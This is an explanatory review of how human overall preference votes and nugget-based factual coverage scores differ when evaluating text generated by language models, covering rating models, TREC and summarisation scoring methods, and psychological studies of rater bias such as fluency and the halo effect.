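# Human Preference for Well-Structured Text and Factual Coverage in the Evaluation of Generated Text

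## What overall preference and factual coverage each measure

Human readers do much of the work of evaluating text written by language models and other automatic systems. Researchers and companies show people two texts that different systems wrote in reply to the same request, ask which is better, and use the answers to rank the systems and to test cheaper automatic scores. An older, narrower method is to count how many of the facts that a good answer should contain appear in the text. The results often agree, but they can differ because readers choosing the better text respond to its layout, length and wording as well as its facts.

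An invented case shows the gap at its plainest. Somebody asks what the Suez Canal is. One system replies with a dense paragraph:

> The Suez Canal runs for about 193 kilometres through Egypt and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, so ships travelling between Europe and Asia don't have to go around Africa. It opened in 1869, and Egypt nationalised it in 1956.

Another system replies with a list:

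- Location: Egypt
- Joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea
- Length: about 193 km
- Opened in 1869
- Egypt nationalised it in 1956
- Spares ships between Europe and Asia the passage around Africa

Both replies contain the same six facts. Suppose an assessor has a key of eight facts for this question: those six, plus the canal's lack of locks and its closure from 1967 to 1975. Each reply contains six of the eight, so each scores 0.75, and no scoring rule that uses only that key can separate them. Many readers would still prefer the list because they can find the opening date without reading the rest, while others would prefer the paragraph because it sounds more like an explanation. Neither choice is a mistake, but a researcher who records only "list preferred" cannot tell whether the reader thought the list held more information or just found it easier to read.

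Overall preference is a rater's single verdict on which of two texts is better, or on how good one text is, with no fixed criterion. Factual coverage is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the text. Presentation is how a writer lays out and words the content, including formatting, length, sentence structure and tone. The texts in the canal example differ only in presentation.

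Factual accuracy, the share of a text's statements that are true, is also a separate measure. If a seventh line falsely claimed that Gustave Eiffel designed the canal, the list's coverage would stay at 0.75, but its accuracy would fall from 1 to 6/7, or 0.86. If the list had only its first line, its accuracy would be 1, but its coverage would be 1/8, or 0.125. Readers can therefore infer little about one measure from a high score on the other.

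These distinctions matter most in metric validation, which tests an automatic metric by how well its scores agree with human judgments. A metric that counts facts might score the two canal answers equally. That same result would be wrong if the human judgment were a preference vote for the list, but right if it were an assessor's count of facts.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known source of overall preferences is the public arena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of language models. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) uses about 7,000 comparisons from Search Arena, which covers models with access to web search. A visitor reads two answers side by side and votes that the left one wins, the right one wins, both are good, or both are bad, with no place to give a reason. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues object that developers can't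 learn from such votes why someone preferred an answer or what to fix.

To get from thousands of single votes to a ranking, analysts commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system one number, its rating, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two ratings. If system A has rating a and system B has rating b, then

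P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two systems with equal ratings each have a one-half probability of winning a vote. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the rating gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If B beats a third system, C, in 70 of 100 votes, the odds are 2.33 and the gap is about 0.85. Adding the gaps puts A about 1.25 above C, so the model predicts that A would win 78% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared them. Predicting results for such pairs is the model's main attraction, since an arena with a hundred systems cannot collect enough votes on every pair.

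The plain model has no outcome for a tie, so analysts drop ties or count each as half a win for both sides. It also doesn't use the content of the texts, only which one won. If one system formats everything as a list and voters like lists, its rating rises just as it would if voters preferred it for covering more facts. Extended versions of the model add terms for length and formatting to separate the effect of style from that of content.

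### Writing, marking and matching nuggets

Coverage scoring, by contrast, starts with an answer key. Most current work descends from a version developed at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot in which eight systems answered 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" and "What is mold?". Questions like these have no single right answer, so partial credit is unavoidable.

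Her assessors first measured something close to overall preference by giving each response one score from 0 to 10 for content and another for organisation. The two assessors on each question interpreted organisation differently, and their organisation scores seemed to follow their content scores closely. This suggests that raters had trouble separating the two qualities even when asked to score them separately.

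Then they went through the responses again more mechanically. An assessor read all the system responses and a definition written by the question's author, and made a list of "information nuggets". A nugget is a fact small enough that the assessor can decide yes or no whether a response contains it. The assessor next marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good definition had to include them. Finally, the assessor read each response and noted which nuggets it contained, counting a repeated nugget once.

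The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets. The three vital ones were his acting, his accident and his treatment. The other three were his activism on spinal cord injury, his autobiography and his activism on embryo research. One system's response mentioned the acting, the accident and the spinal cord activism. Voorhees computed recall over vital nuggets only, so the response's recall was two out of three. The spinal cord activism did not add to recall because she held that a system should neither gain nor lose by including non-vital nuggets.

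Recall alone was not enough for a final score because, as Voorhees pointed out, a system could get full marks on every question by returning the entire document collection. The standard remedy is to compute precision as well, the share of a response's facts that belong there. But that requires someone to count all the facts in a response, which her assessors found unworkable in a trial. It is unclear, for example, how many facts are in the statement that Reeve stars on Sunday in a television remake of *Rear Window*. So she used length as a stand-in. Each matched nugget, vital or not, added 100 characters, not counting spaces, to a response's allowance. A response within its allowance had a precision of 1, and a longer one lost the fraction of its length that exceeded the allowance. This assumes that readers prefer the shorter of two definitions with the same content.

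The final score combined precision P and recall R in the standard F-measure:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

β sets how much more recall counts than precision. Voorhees used 5, a value she called arbitrary, which makes the length penalty very light. The Reeve response ran to fewer than 200 characters against an allowance of 300, so its precision was 1 and its F score about 0.68. Padding it to 600 characters would halve its precision but lower F only to 0.66. With β at 1, the same padding would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.57. The choice of β also changed the pilot's ranking. A system whose responses averaged 165 characters rose from fourth with β at 5 to first when she gave precision more weight, overtaking one that averaged 936. Somebody has to decide before scoring starts how much a reader should value brevity, because that can't be determined from the nuggets.

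With β set to 5, two assessors working separately ranked the eight systems in the same order, except for one pair with very close scores. This result was encouraging enough for TREC to adopt the method. NIST's *Overview* of the 2003 question answering track lists definition questions alongside factoid and list questions in the main task.

### From the Pyramid method to Atomic Content Units

Summarisation researchers arrived at much the same idea in a different way. They can usually compare a summary with a reference, which is a person's summary of the same article, so the key can come from the reference. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method, which *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) describes. Annotators break several reference summaries of the same source into content units, each a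 phrase or short sentence that states a single fact. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it. If four people summarise a history of the Suez Canal and all four give the opening date, that unit has a weight of 4, while a detail that only one of them mentions has a weight of 1. A new summary's score is the normalised sum of the weights of the units it contains.

The weights serve the same purpose as the vital label at TREC, but they come from what several writers independently chose to include, so no one has to declare a fact important. This requires several references for every source and a good deal of expert labour. A 2019 revision by Shapira and colleagues dropped the merging and weighting of units.

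In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) simplified the approach further with the Atomic Content Unit, or ACU. They extract facts from one reference summary, stopping when splitting a fact further would not make an annotator's decision clearer. Each sentence yields one unit for its main clause and one for each additional fact, with just enough context from the main clause to make sense alone. The units are unweighted. Annotators then decide whether each fact appears in a system's summary. The units are written only once per reference, so later researchers can reuse them to evaluate newer systems.

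Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that a practical definition of "atomic" may be impossible. *QAPyramid* (2024) objects that the definition they give remains ambiguous and proposes a more formal scheme. In one news dataset that Nawrath and colleagues used, the references average 64 words and 10.6 units, or about six words per fact.

People can agree on matching. Liu and colleagues measured agreement among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.753 for single units and 0.757 for whole-summary scores, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 for crowdworkers in two earlier collections of summary judgments. Liu and colleagues wrote all the units themselves, so their alpha values don't measure how far different people would agree on which facts belong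 in the key.

The basic ACU score is the simplest formula in this field:

f = matched units / all units

Since f is pure recall, a longer summary has more chances to score. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a normalised score, which multiplies f by a penalty for running longer than the reference:

normalised f = f × exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|) / α))

Here |s| is the length of the summary in words, |r| is the length of the reference, and α is a positive number that controls how harsh the penalty is (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha). If the summary is no longer than the reference, the expression inside the exponential is 0 and the multiplier is 1. The multiplier shrinks as the summary grows beyond the length of the reference.

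For example, if a 50-word reference holds 10 units and α is 2, a 50-word summary that matches 6 units scores 0.60 before and after normalisation. A 75-word summary that matches 7 units has a higher raw score, 0.70. But it is 50% longer than the reference, so the exponent is −0.5 / 2 = −0.25, the multiplier is 0.78, and the normalised score is about 0.55, lower than the shorter summary's.

The reversal depends on α, and with any value above roughly 3.2 the 75-word summary would have kept the higher score. Liu and colleagues choose α so that the normalised score no longer correlates with length across the summaries they annotated. This is a sensible convention, but it assumes that longer summaries as a group deserve no higher scores than shorter ones.

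Reversals also happen with real systems. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, summaries by BART averaged 71 words and a raw ACU score of 38.8 out of 100, while those by GLOBAL averaged 55.5 words and scored 36.4. After normalising for length, GLOBAL led by 34.1 to 32.3. The reference summaries averaged 55 words. Which system covers its sources better depends on whether length should count. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate quality. They also compared ACU scoring with three other ways of collecting human judgments.

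### Automating the nuggets

Human coverage scoring is slow. In 2024, TREC revived nuggets for a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes its answer from documents retrieved by a search. NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours per question to write a key from scratch, and the track had 301 questions. The organisers built a tool called AutoNuggetizer to do some or all of this work. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool in detail.

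It follows the 2003 steps but uses a language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o, to carry them out. The model reads the passages relevant to a question in batches and keeps revising a list of up to 30 nuggets, each between 1 and 12 words long. In a separate pass it labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the 20 most important. To score an answer, the model receives it with at most ten nuggets at a time and labels each nugget as "support", "partial support" or "no support".

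Partial support can be scored in two ways. Strict scoring gives a nugget 1 point for full support and nothing otherwise, while partial-credit scoring also gives half a point for partial support. Either score can be computed over all nuggets or only the vital ones. The track's main measure is the strict score over vital nuggets.

How much rides on these choices is clear from an example that Pradeep and colleagues print in full. The question asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade, and the answer is an essay-like paragraph by GPT-4o. The program wrote 15 nuggets for it. The NIST assessor, who started from machine suggestions and edited them, ended up with 18. Working the scores out from the two printed lists gives the following:

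| Score for the same answer | Automatic nuggets, automatic matching | Edited nuggets, human matching |
|---|---|---|
| Vital nuggets, strict | 4 of 9 = 0.44 | 1 of 6 = 0.17 |
| Vital nuggets, partial credit | 5.5 of 9 = 0.61 | 1 of 6 = 0.17 |
| All nuggets, strict | 6 of 15 = 0.40 | 5 of 18 = 0.28 |
| All nuggets, partial credit | 9.5 of 15 = 0.63 | 5 of 18 = 0.28 |

The same answer therefore scores anywhere from 0.17 to 0.63. Some of the spread comes from differences between the nugget lists. The assessor demoted the facts about firearms and war captives to "okay" and promoted to "vital" the point that rulers encouraged European traders to come to their ports, which the answer never makes. Some of the spread comes from how the human and GPT-4o matched nuggets to the answer. Both lists contain, word for word, the nugget that African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The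 answer mentions taking captives to the coast but not forts, which GPT-4o labelled as support and the human as no support. GPT-4o was stricter about guns, which the answer includes among the goods that rulers received. The human gave full support to a nugget about firearms, while GPT-4o gave only partial support to a near-identical one.

In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o match answers to 36 questions against the same human-edited nuggets. GPT-4o was stricter overall. It found full support in 27.2% of cases, compared with 35.6% for people, and used the partial label almost three times as often.

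Such differences matter less when the aim is to rank systems. Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 sets of answers by fully automatic scoring and compared the result with the ranking produced when people matched the answers to edited nuggets. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. When strict vital scores were averaged over questions, tau was 0.887, so the rankings agreed on about 94 of every 100 pairs of systems. It fell to 0.727 against keys that assessors had written without machine suggestions, though on only 20 questions. Agreement was far weaker within a single question, where the average tau was 0.490, or about 75 pairs in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Keeping the edited nuggets and automating only the matching raised that average to 0.662. They conclude that the automatic version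 is inadequate for debugging individual answers.

Nawrath and colleagues found the same pattern in summarisation with a simpler method. They replaced human-written content units with the plain sentences of the reference summary, and had a model check whether each sentence's content appeared in a system's summary. This ranked whole systems almost as well as the human-written units did, with correlations to human Pyramid scores of 0.93 against 0.95 on one dataset and 0.97 against 0.98 on another. It was much worse at telling apart individual summaries of the same article. On very short summaries the correlation was 0.37, against 0.70 for the human-written units. Errors in the units average out over hundreds of texts, but they can distort a comparison between a coverage score and a preference vote, because a vote is always about two particular texts.

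The 2025 TREC track used newer models but kept the same evaluation logic. Several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed nuggets independently, and GPT-4.1 merged them. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the strict vital score remained the track's measure. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found this score too severe when a question has only a few nuggets, so for their arena data they used partial credit over all nuggets. With three vital nuggets, for example, a strict score can take only four values, so many pairs of answers will tie.

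### The limits of coverage scores

Every coverage score depends on who chose the units. In the slave-trade example, two reasonable lists produce very different scores. Summarisation has the same problem one step earlier, because an ACU key can only be as good as the reference summary behind it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that writing units is partly subjective, but argue that this should not bias a comparison because every system is scored against the same list. That holds if the list's quirks are unrelated to the differences between the systems, but not if, say, the list favours dates and figures and one system specialises in them. Machine drafts may also influence the people who edit them, which Pradeep and colleagues offer as one possible reason why automatic scores agree better with edited keys than with keys written from scratch.

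Facts outside the reference list don't raise the coverage score. If a third reply to the Suez question explained that the canal was the trigger for the crisis of 1956, a reader might find that the most useful sentence of all, but it would add nothing to the score because it isn't among the eight facts in the key. Under length normalisation, it could even lower the score, because the formula counts words regardless of whether they are useful. Liu and colleagues call their multiplier a redundancy penalty, but it penalises any length beyond the reference, redundant or not.

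Without a length penalty, recall never falls when text is added to an answer, so padding cannot lower the score and sometimes raises it. TREC limits this effect by capping answers at 400 words. Even under the cap, Pradeep and colleagues saw vital-nugget scores rise with answer length, although answers of equal length varied widely in how many vital nuggets they contained. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects for length differently, by reporting nugget density alongside recall. Nugget density is the number of covered nuggets divided by the number of sentences. The paper's experiments also show that coverage scores become inflated when system builders know or can guess the nugget list.

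Coverage also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. An answer can contain every vital nugget and still make false statements. Pradeep and colleagues state that their nugget scores do not account for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. TREC handles part of this with a separate test, in which an assessor checks each sentence of an answer against the document it cites. In an example from Upadhyay and colleagues, a sentence on how COVID-19 disrupted sport reads well and may well be true, but it counts as unsupported because the cited page contains nothing about it. This test measures sourcing and not strictly accuracy, because a cited document can itself be wrong.

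A coverage score ignores presentation by design, so it is useful for checking whether a preferred text contained more of the required facts. But a text that includes every required fact can get full marks even if none of them is easy to find.

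## How raters arrive at an overall judgment

A fact can influence raters only if they notice it, and raters comparing two answers read some parts closely and skip others. They notice layout and tone almost at once, but they need time, and often expertise, to check whether a statement is true. Their impression of the whole answer can also affect how they judge its separate qualities.

### What raters read

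A vote doesn't show how the rater read the responses. To capture some of that reading, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred all the text on a rating page, so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 crowdworkers to compare ten pairs of chatbot responses each, with three people judging each pair. The responses came from a 2022 collection and averaged between 130 and 142 words.

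De Langis and colleagues counted a word as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompt. Even attentive readers spend almost no time on words such as "a" and "the", so the raters didn't necessarily miss 45% of the content. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to follow 24 people with at least a master's degree as they judged answers that averaged 58 words. The participants' eyes never settled on about half of the words. Few people would give up halfway through such a short text, so much of this skipping was probably normal reading.

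Where raters skip words is more informative than how many they skip. De Langis and colleagues found that raters rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the response they later rejected. The researchers suggest that people often recognise the weaker response early and don't bother to finish it.

Raters treat answers from newer models similarly. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 crowdworkers who asked questions of models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3. On average, people gave most of their attention to the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answer at all. The further they read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, though the effect eventually levelled off. Chang and colleagues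 think people finish the answers they like, but people may also like an answer more because they have read more of it.

A fact in the last sentence adds as much to a coverage score as one in the first, but a rater who stops reading halfway never sees it. If two answers contain the same facts but one puts the important ones first, raters may believe that answer contains more.

Raters also seem to lean towards an answer before they finish. In 54% of trials in the mouse-tracking study, they went back to a section they had already left. They re-read the response they chose in 38% of cases and the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check before submitting. A rater who makes only that check will not look again at the other answer's strengths.

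Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, compared with about 0.75 when crowdworkers matched single facts to summaries in the study by Liu and colleagues. Raters who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often, probably because those pairs were harder to decide. But raters who agreed had read about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily make judgments worse. It is only weak evidence that skimmers judge facts well, because two people who both stop early can agree and miss the same error.

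The blurred page is an imperfect model of ordinary rating because it slows people down and hides the headings and bold type they would normally see at a glance.

### What takes work to check

A rater can see within seconds that an answer is long, is formatted as a list, or is a refusal. Finding a false date is much harder, because the rater has to suspect the date and then look it up.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much crowdworkers agreed on different types of error, using Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of all the types. They attribute the difference partly to the effort of checking facts.

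Their payment figures suggest how much effort raters put in. Crowdworkers earned 30 pence for giving overall scores to a pair of outputs, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than a minute and a half. For some pairs, the request included a whole news article. People who marked errors earned 60 pence a pair, which works out at under three minutes to read two outputs and check both for every type of error. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had time to look up only a few.

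For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to choose between two answers to a question in their own field and explain the choice. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

Better models may make errors harder to notice. Chang and colleagues had people ask about topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well. They remark that answers from widely used models seldom contain mistakes that such users would find obvious. Preferences between these answers were hard to predict from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading only the question and the two answers, picked the preferred one 53% of the time. Models trained on the text of other comparisons reached about 55%, and a model that also used gaze and mouse data reached 64%. Some answers came from models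 that the researchers had told to use bullet points, but knowing which answers these were did not improve the predictions.

### Processing fluency

When people can't easily check a statement, they may rely on how easy it was to take in, which psychologists call its processing fluency. In the classic experiment on fluency and truth, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white computer screen and asked whether each was true. Half of the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read.

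The students judged geography statements in easy-to-read colours true significantly more often than chance would predict, and those in hard-to-read colours about as often as chance, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement also makes people more likely to believe it, and that effect is nearly four times as large.

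Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, reviews later work and explains why something as irrelevant as colour can affect a reader's judgment. People notice whether a text feels easy or hard to read, but are poor at telling why. A muddled argument, bad light and tiredness all make reading feel hard in much the same way. In one experiment he describes, people expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font, because they mistook the difficulty of reading for the difficulty of exercising.

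Schwarz notes that fluency has more influence when it changes from one item to the next than when each person sees only easy or only difficult material. Rating two answers side by side creates this contrast. Schwarz also notes that people rely less on the feeling of fluency when they have other relevant information in mind and the time and motivation to use it, or when they put the feeling down to an irrelevant cause. Annotation guidelines that tell raters how to treat formatting use this last effect.

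None of the geography statements resembled a chatbot's answer, and a coloured font is a much cruder difference than a well-organised list. Marking handwritten work is a closer parallel. Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, state that assessors systematically give better marks to highly legible handwriting. The eye-tracking data provide suggestive evidence for typed answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent more time per word on answers with lower ratings in the original dataset, even though the higher-rated answers had slightly longer words. But the higher-rated answers were also much longer overall, and people may have skimmed more of them.

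Ease of processing is sometimes a useful cue. Schwarz points out that material is easier to process when it is internally coherent and fits what the reader already knows, and both are somewhat related to accuracy. Someone who wants an explanation also has good reason to prefer one they can follow. Fluency distorts a judgment only when the reader takes ease as evidence of something else, such as truth or completeness.

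### The halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on judgments of particular qualities. Psychologists had known of it for decades when Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested whether it could change judgments that people had enough information to make independently.

In one experiment, 118 students each watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a French accent. In one interview he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was cold and said that students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. Half the students saw each version. They then rated how much they liked him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

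Students who saw the warm version rated how much they liked him at an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, and the others averaged 3.18. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the great majority of the second group found it irritating. Nisbett and Wilson also showed both films without sound to another 34 students, to check that he hadn't just smiled more in one interview. Those students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions.

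Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1974 study by Landy and Sigall that is closer to rating text. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed the writer was unattractive. The difference was very pronounced when the essay was poor.

A halo effect could explain why organisation scores followed content scores in Voorhees's pilot, but answers with good content may also have been better organised. Nisbett and Wilson ran an experiment because studies that only correlate ratings cannot rule out this second explanation.

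### Ten types of error and one overall score

Hosking and colleagues wanted to know which faults lower an overall score. They collected 900 outputs that responded to three kinds of request: summarise a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. Four language models of the time wrote most of the outputs, and the rest were the human-written texts that came with the datasets. One group of crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained each of ten types of error:

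- harmful content
- faulty grammar or spelling
- claims or offers beyond what a chatbot can do, such as making a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- failure to follow the requested format or length
- irrelevant content
- factual errors
- inconsistency with information in the request
- self-contradiction

They then used a regression to estimate how far each type of error lowers the overall score:

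predicted score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here b is the expected score of an output with no errors. Each e is 1 if most annotators marked that type of error in the output and 0 if most did not, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. Hosking and colleagues chose the weights with Lasso regression, which fits the predictions to the real scores as ordinary regression does, but adds a penalty for the total size of the weights. As a result, a type of error that does little to improve the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero.

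Six of the ten types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had a much larger weight than any other type, including factual errors and inconsistency with the request. This is all the more striking because annotators found refusals in only about 2% of outputs, compared with 6% for factual errors. The four types with no weight were the rarest, and Lasso's penalty affects rare errors most because accounting for them improves few predictions. The result therefore doesn't show that readers are indifferent to, say, harmful content.

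Factual errors may have a low weight because readers don't mind them much or because they don't notice them. Nobody had told the people giving overall scores to check facts, so they may have missed errors they would otherwise have penalised. The annotators' error marks were also unreliable, and both missed errors and false alarms pull a regression weight towards zero. Hosking and colleagues conclude only that a single score is likely to obscure factual failures, which is true under either explanation.

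The study also checked whether annotators were paying attention by including a "distractor" in some pairs, an output that the same model had written for a different request. Suppose, for example, that the request is to summarise an article about tax and the output summarises one about football. Annotators should mark the output as irrelevant, but if it summarises the football article correctly, they should not mark it as containing factual errors, because the instructions told them to judge those regardless of the request. Annotators rated the distractor below the other output more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They did not mark distractors down for repetition, refusal or formatting, but they wrongly marked them as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions.

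Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decide a response is bad and then expect to find other faults in it, which would be a halo effect. The effect appeared in two judgments that take some work, but not in judgments of refusal and repetition, which are easier to see. Some annotators may instead have considered a summary of the wrong article "factually incorrect" despite the instructions. Either way, asking about factual errors separately did not measure them independently of other faults.

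The order of the questions may also matter. When people marked errors before giving an overall score, their scores correlated more strongly with the error marks than the other group's scores did in almost every case. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that looking for certain errors makes people give them more weight. Because the same person gave both sets of ratings, part of the correlation could also come from a poor overall impression leading that person to mark more errors.

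### Confident wording and missed errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the outputs by adding hidden instructions that told the models to write cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex language. They compared the results with outputs written without these instructions. The instructions clearly changed the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B began its cautious reply with "I don't know much about making sloe gin", while its assertive reply went straight to a recipe.

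This produced 1,500 outputs. As before, one group of crowdworkers gave overall scores and another marked errors, while a third rated how assertive and how complex each output was. Hosking and colleagues also carefully checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error, to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers had missed. Leaving out refusals, the shares of outputs marked as containing a factual error were:

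| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the authors in every row, and they did worst with assertive outputs, where their rate was about a tenth of the authors'. In the first three rows, the order of the crowdworkers' error rates is the reverse of the authors'. Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive outputs and the most in cautious outputs, where the authors found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues note that cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

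The authors' column covers only 300 outputs across five conditions, or about 60 each, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. The table therefore doesn't reliably show that assertive outputs contain more errors than ordinary ones. It is better evidence that crowdworkers saw fewer errors as the tone became more confident, and there is no sign that the outputs actually contained fewer.

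Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did those rated as more complex (0.53). Hosking and colleagues say the direction of cause is hard to determine, because good answers may come across as assertive. The hidden instructions provide a little evidence on this. Telling models to be assertive raised the average quality score slightly, and telling them to be cautious produced the lowest scores of all. But those instructions also changed the content. When models were told to be cautious, for instance, refusals rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24%, and readers have good reason to mark down a refusal.

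Asking for complex language raised quality scores slightly, which is hard to explain if people simply prefer whatever is easiest to process. Hosking and colleagues had expected a result like this because difficult words can make a writer seem knowledgeable. Crowdworkers also tended to see simple outputs as less assertive, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of complexity from that of assertiveness.

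The models in these experiments are long out of date, so their error rates don't apply to current systems, but the crowdworkers' difficulty in seeing through a confident tone depends less on the model. Hosking and colleagues also saw preliminary signs that training on preferences encourages that tone. Llama 2 13B Chat, whose developers used human preferences as a reward in training, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Command 52B, whose training used preference scores in a different way, was less assertive at the same quality, so a model can score well without sounding more confident. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in assertiveness.

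### The reasons raters give

To find out why people prefer one answer to another, Xu and colleagues collected 260 expert judgments, each with a paragraph of explanation. The questions came from Reddit forums where people ask for simple explanations or ask historians questions. Experts compared either a human answer with one by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, or two human answers.

Xu and colleagues then took 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project whose model searched the web before answering. They noted which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which had decided the choice. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness, the quality closest to factual coverage, was decisive in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers were much more likely to base their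 choice on conciseness or on specific details, which they could judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally frequent in each.

Judging completeness can require knowledge of the subject. One expert compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred the answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes to the one that gave a single theory, and added that both had left out genetics. A crowdworker without that knowledge could have counted the causes in each answer, but wouldn't have known that genetics was missing from both.

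The comparison between the groups is rough because they judged different questions and answers from different models. Experts also had to explain every choice, while crowdworkers could skip the explanation, and experts wrote about three times as much on average. Longer explanations have more room to mention factuality, so some of the gap between 36 and 20 may reflect length. These differences are less of a problem for the finding on ease of understanding, where the two groups gave the same answer. The experts sometimes disagreed with one another. Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement is reasonable, because people can give different weights to qualities such as completeness and brevity. They take this as a reason to score the qualities separately, and a test of 12 automatic metrics in the same paper also supports doing so.

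It is less clear that stated reasons are the real causes of a choice. Nisbett and Wilson tested this with the students who had watched the Belgian instructor. They asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking him had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and most said it hadn't. They asked another 56 whether those features had affected how much they liked him. The students who had seen the cold version said his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. The experiment had shown roughly the reverse, since his appearance and mannerisms were the same in both films and only his attitude had changed. When the experimenters pressed them afterwards, most students stuck to their denials, some of them heatedly.

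Nisbett and Wilson allow that these students could have been partly right. If his accent was unattractive, it may have lowered their opinion of him, and the students who saw the warm version were wrong to think it had no effect. Even so, one of the two groups was wrong about its own reasons. A rater who writes that an answer was "more accurate" could be making the same mistake, having liked the answer for its confident tone and therefore judged it accurate. Hosking and colleagues raise this objection to the explanations that Xu and colleagues collected, saying that introspection is unlikely to reveal all of an annotator's biases.

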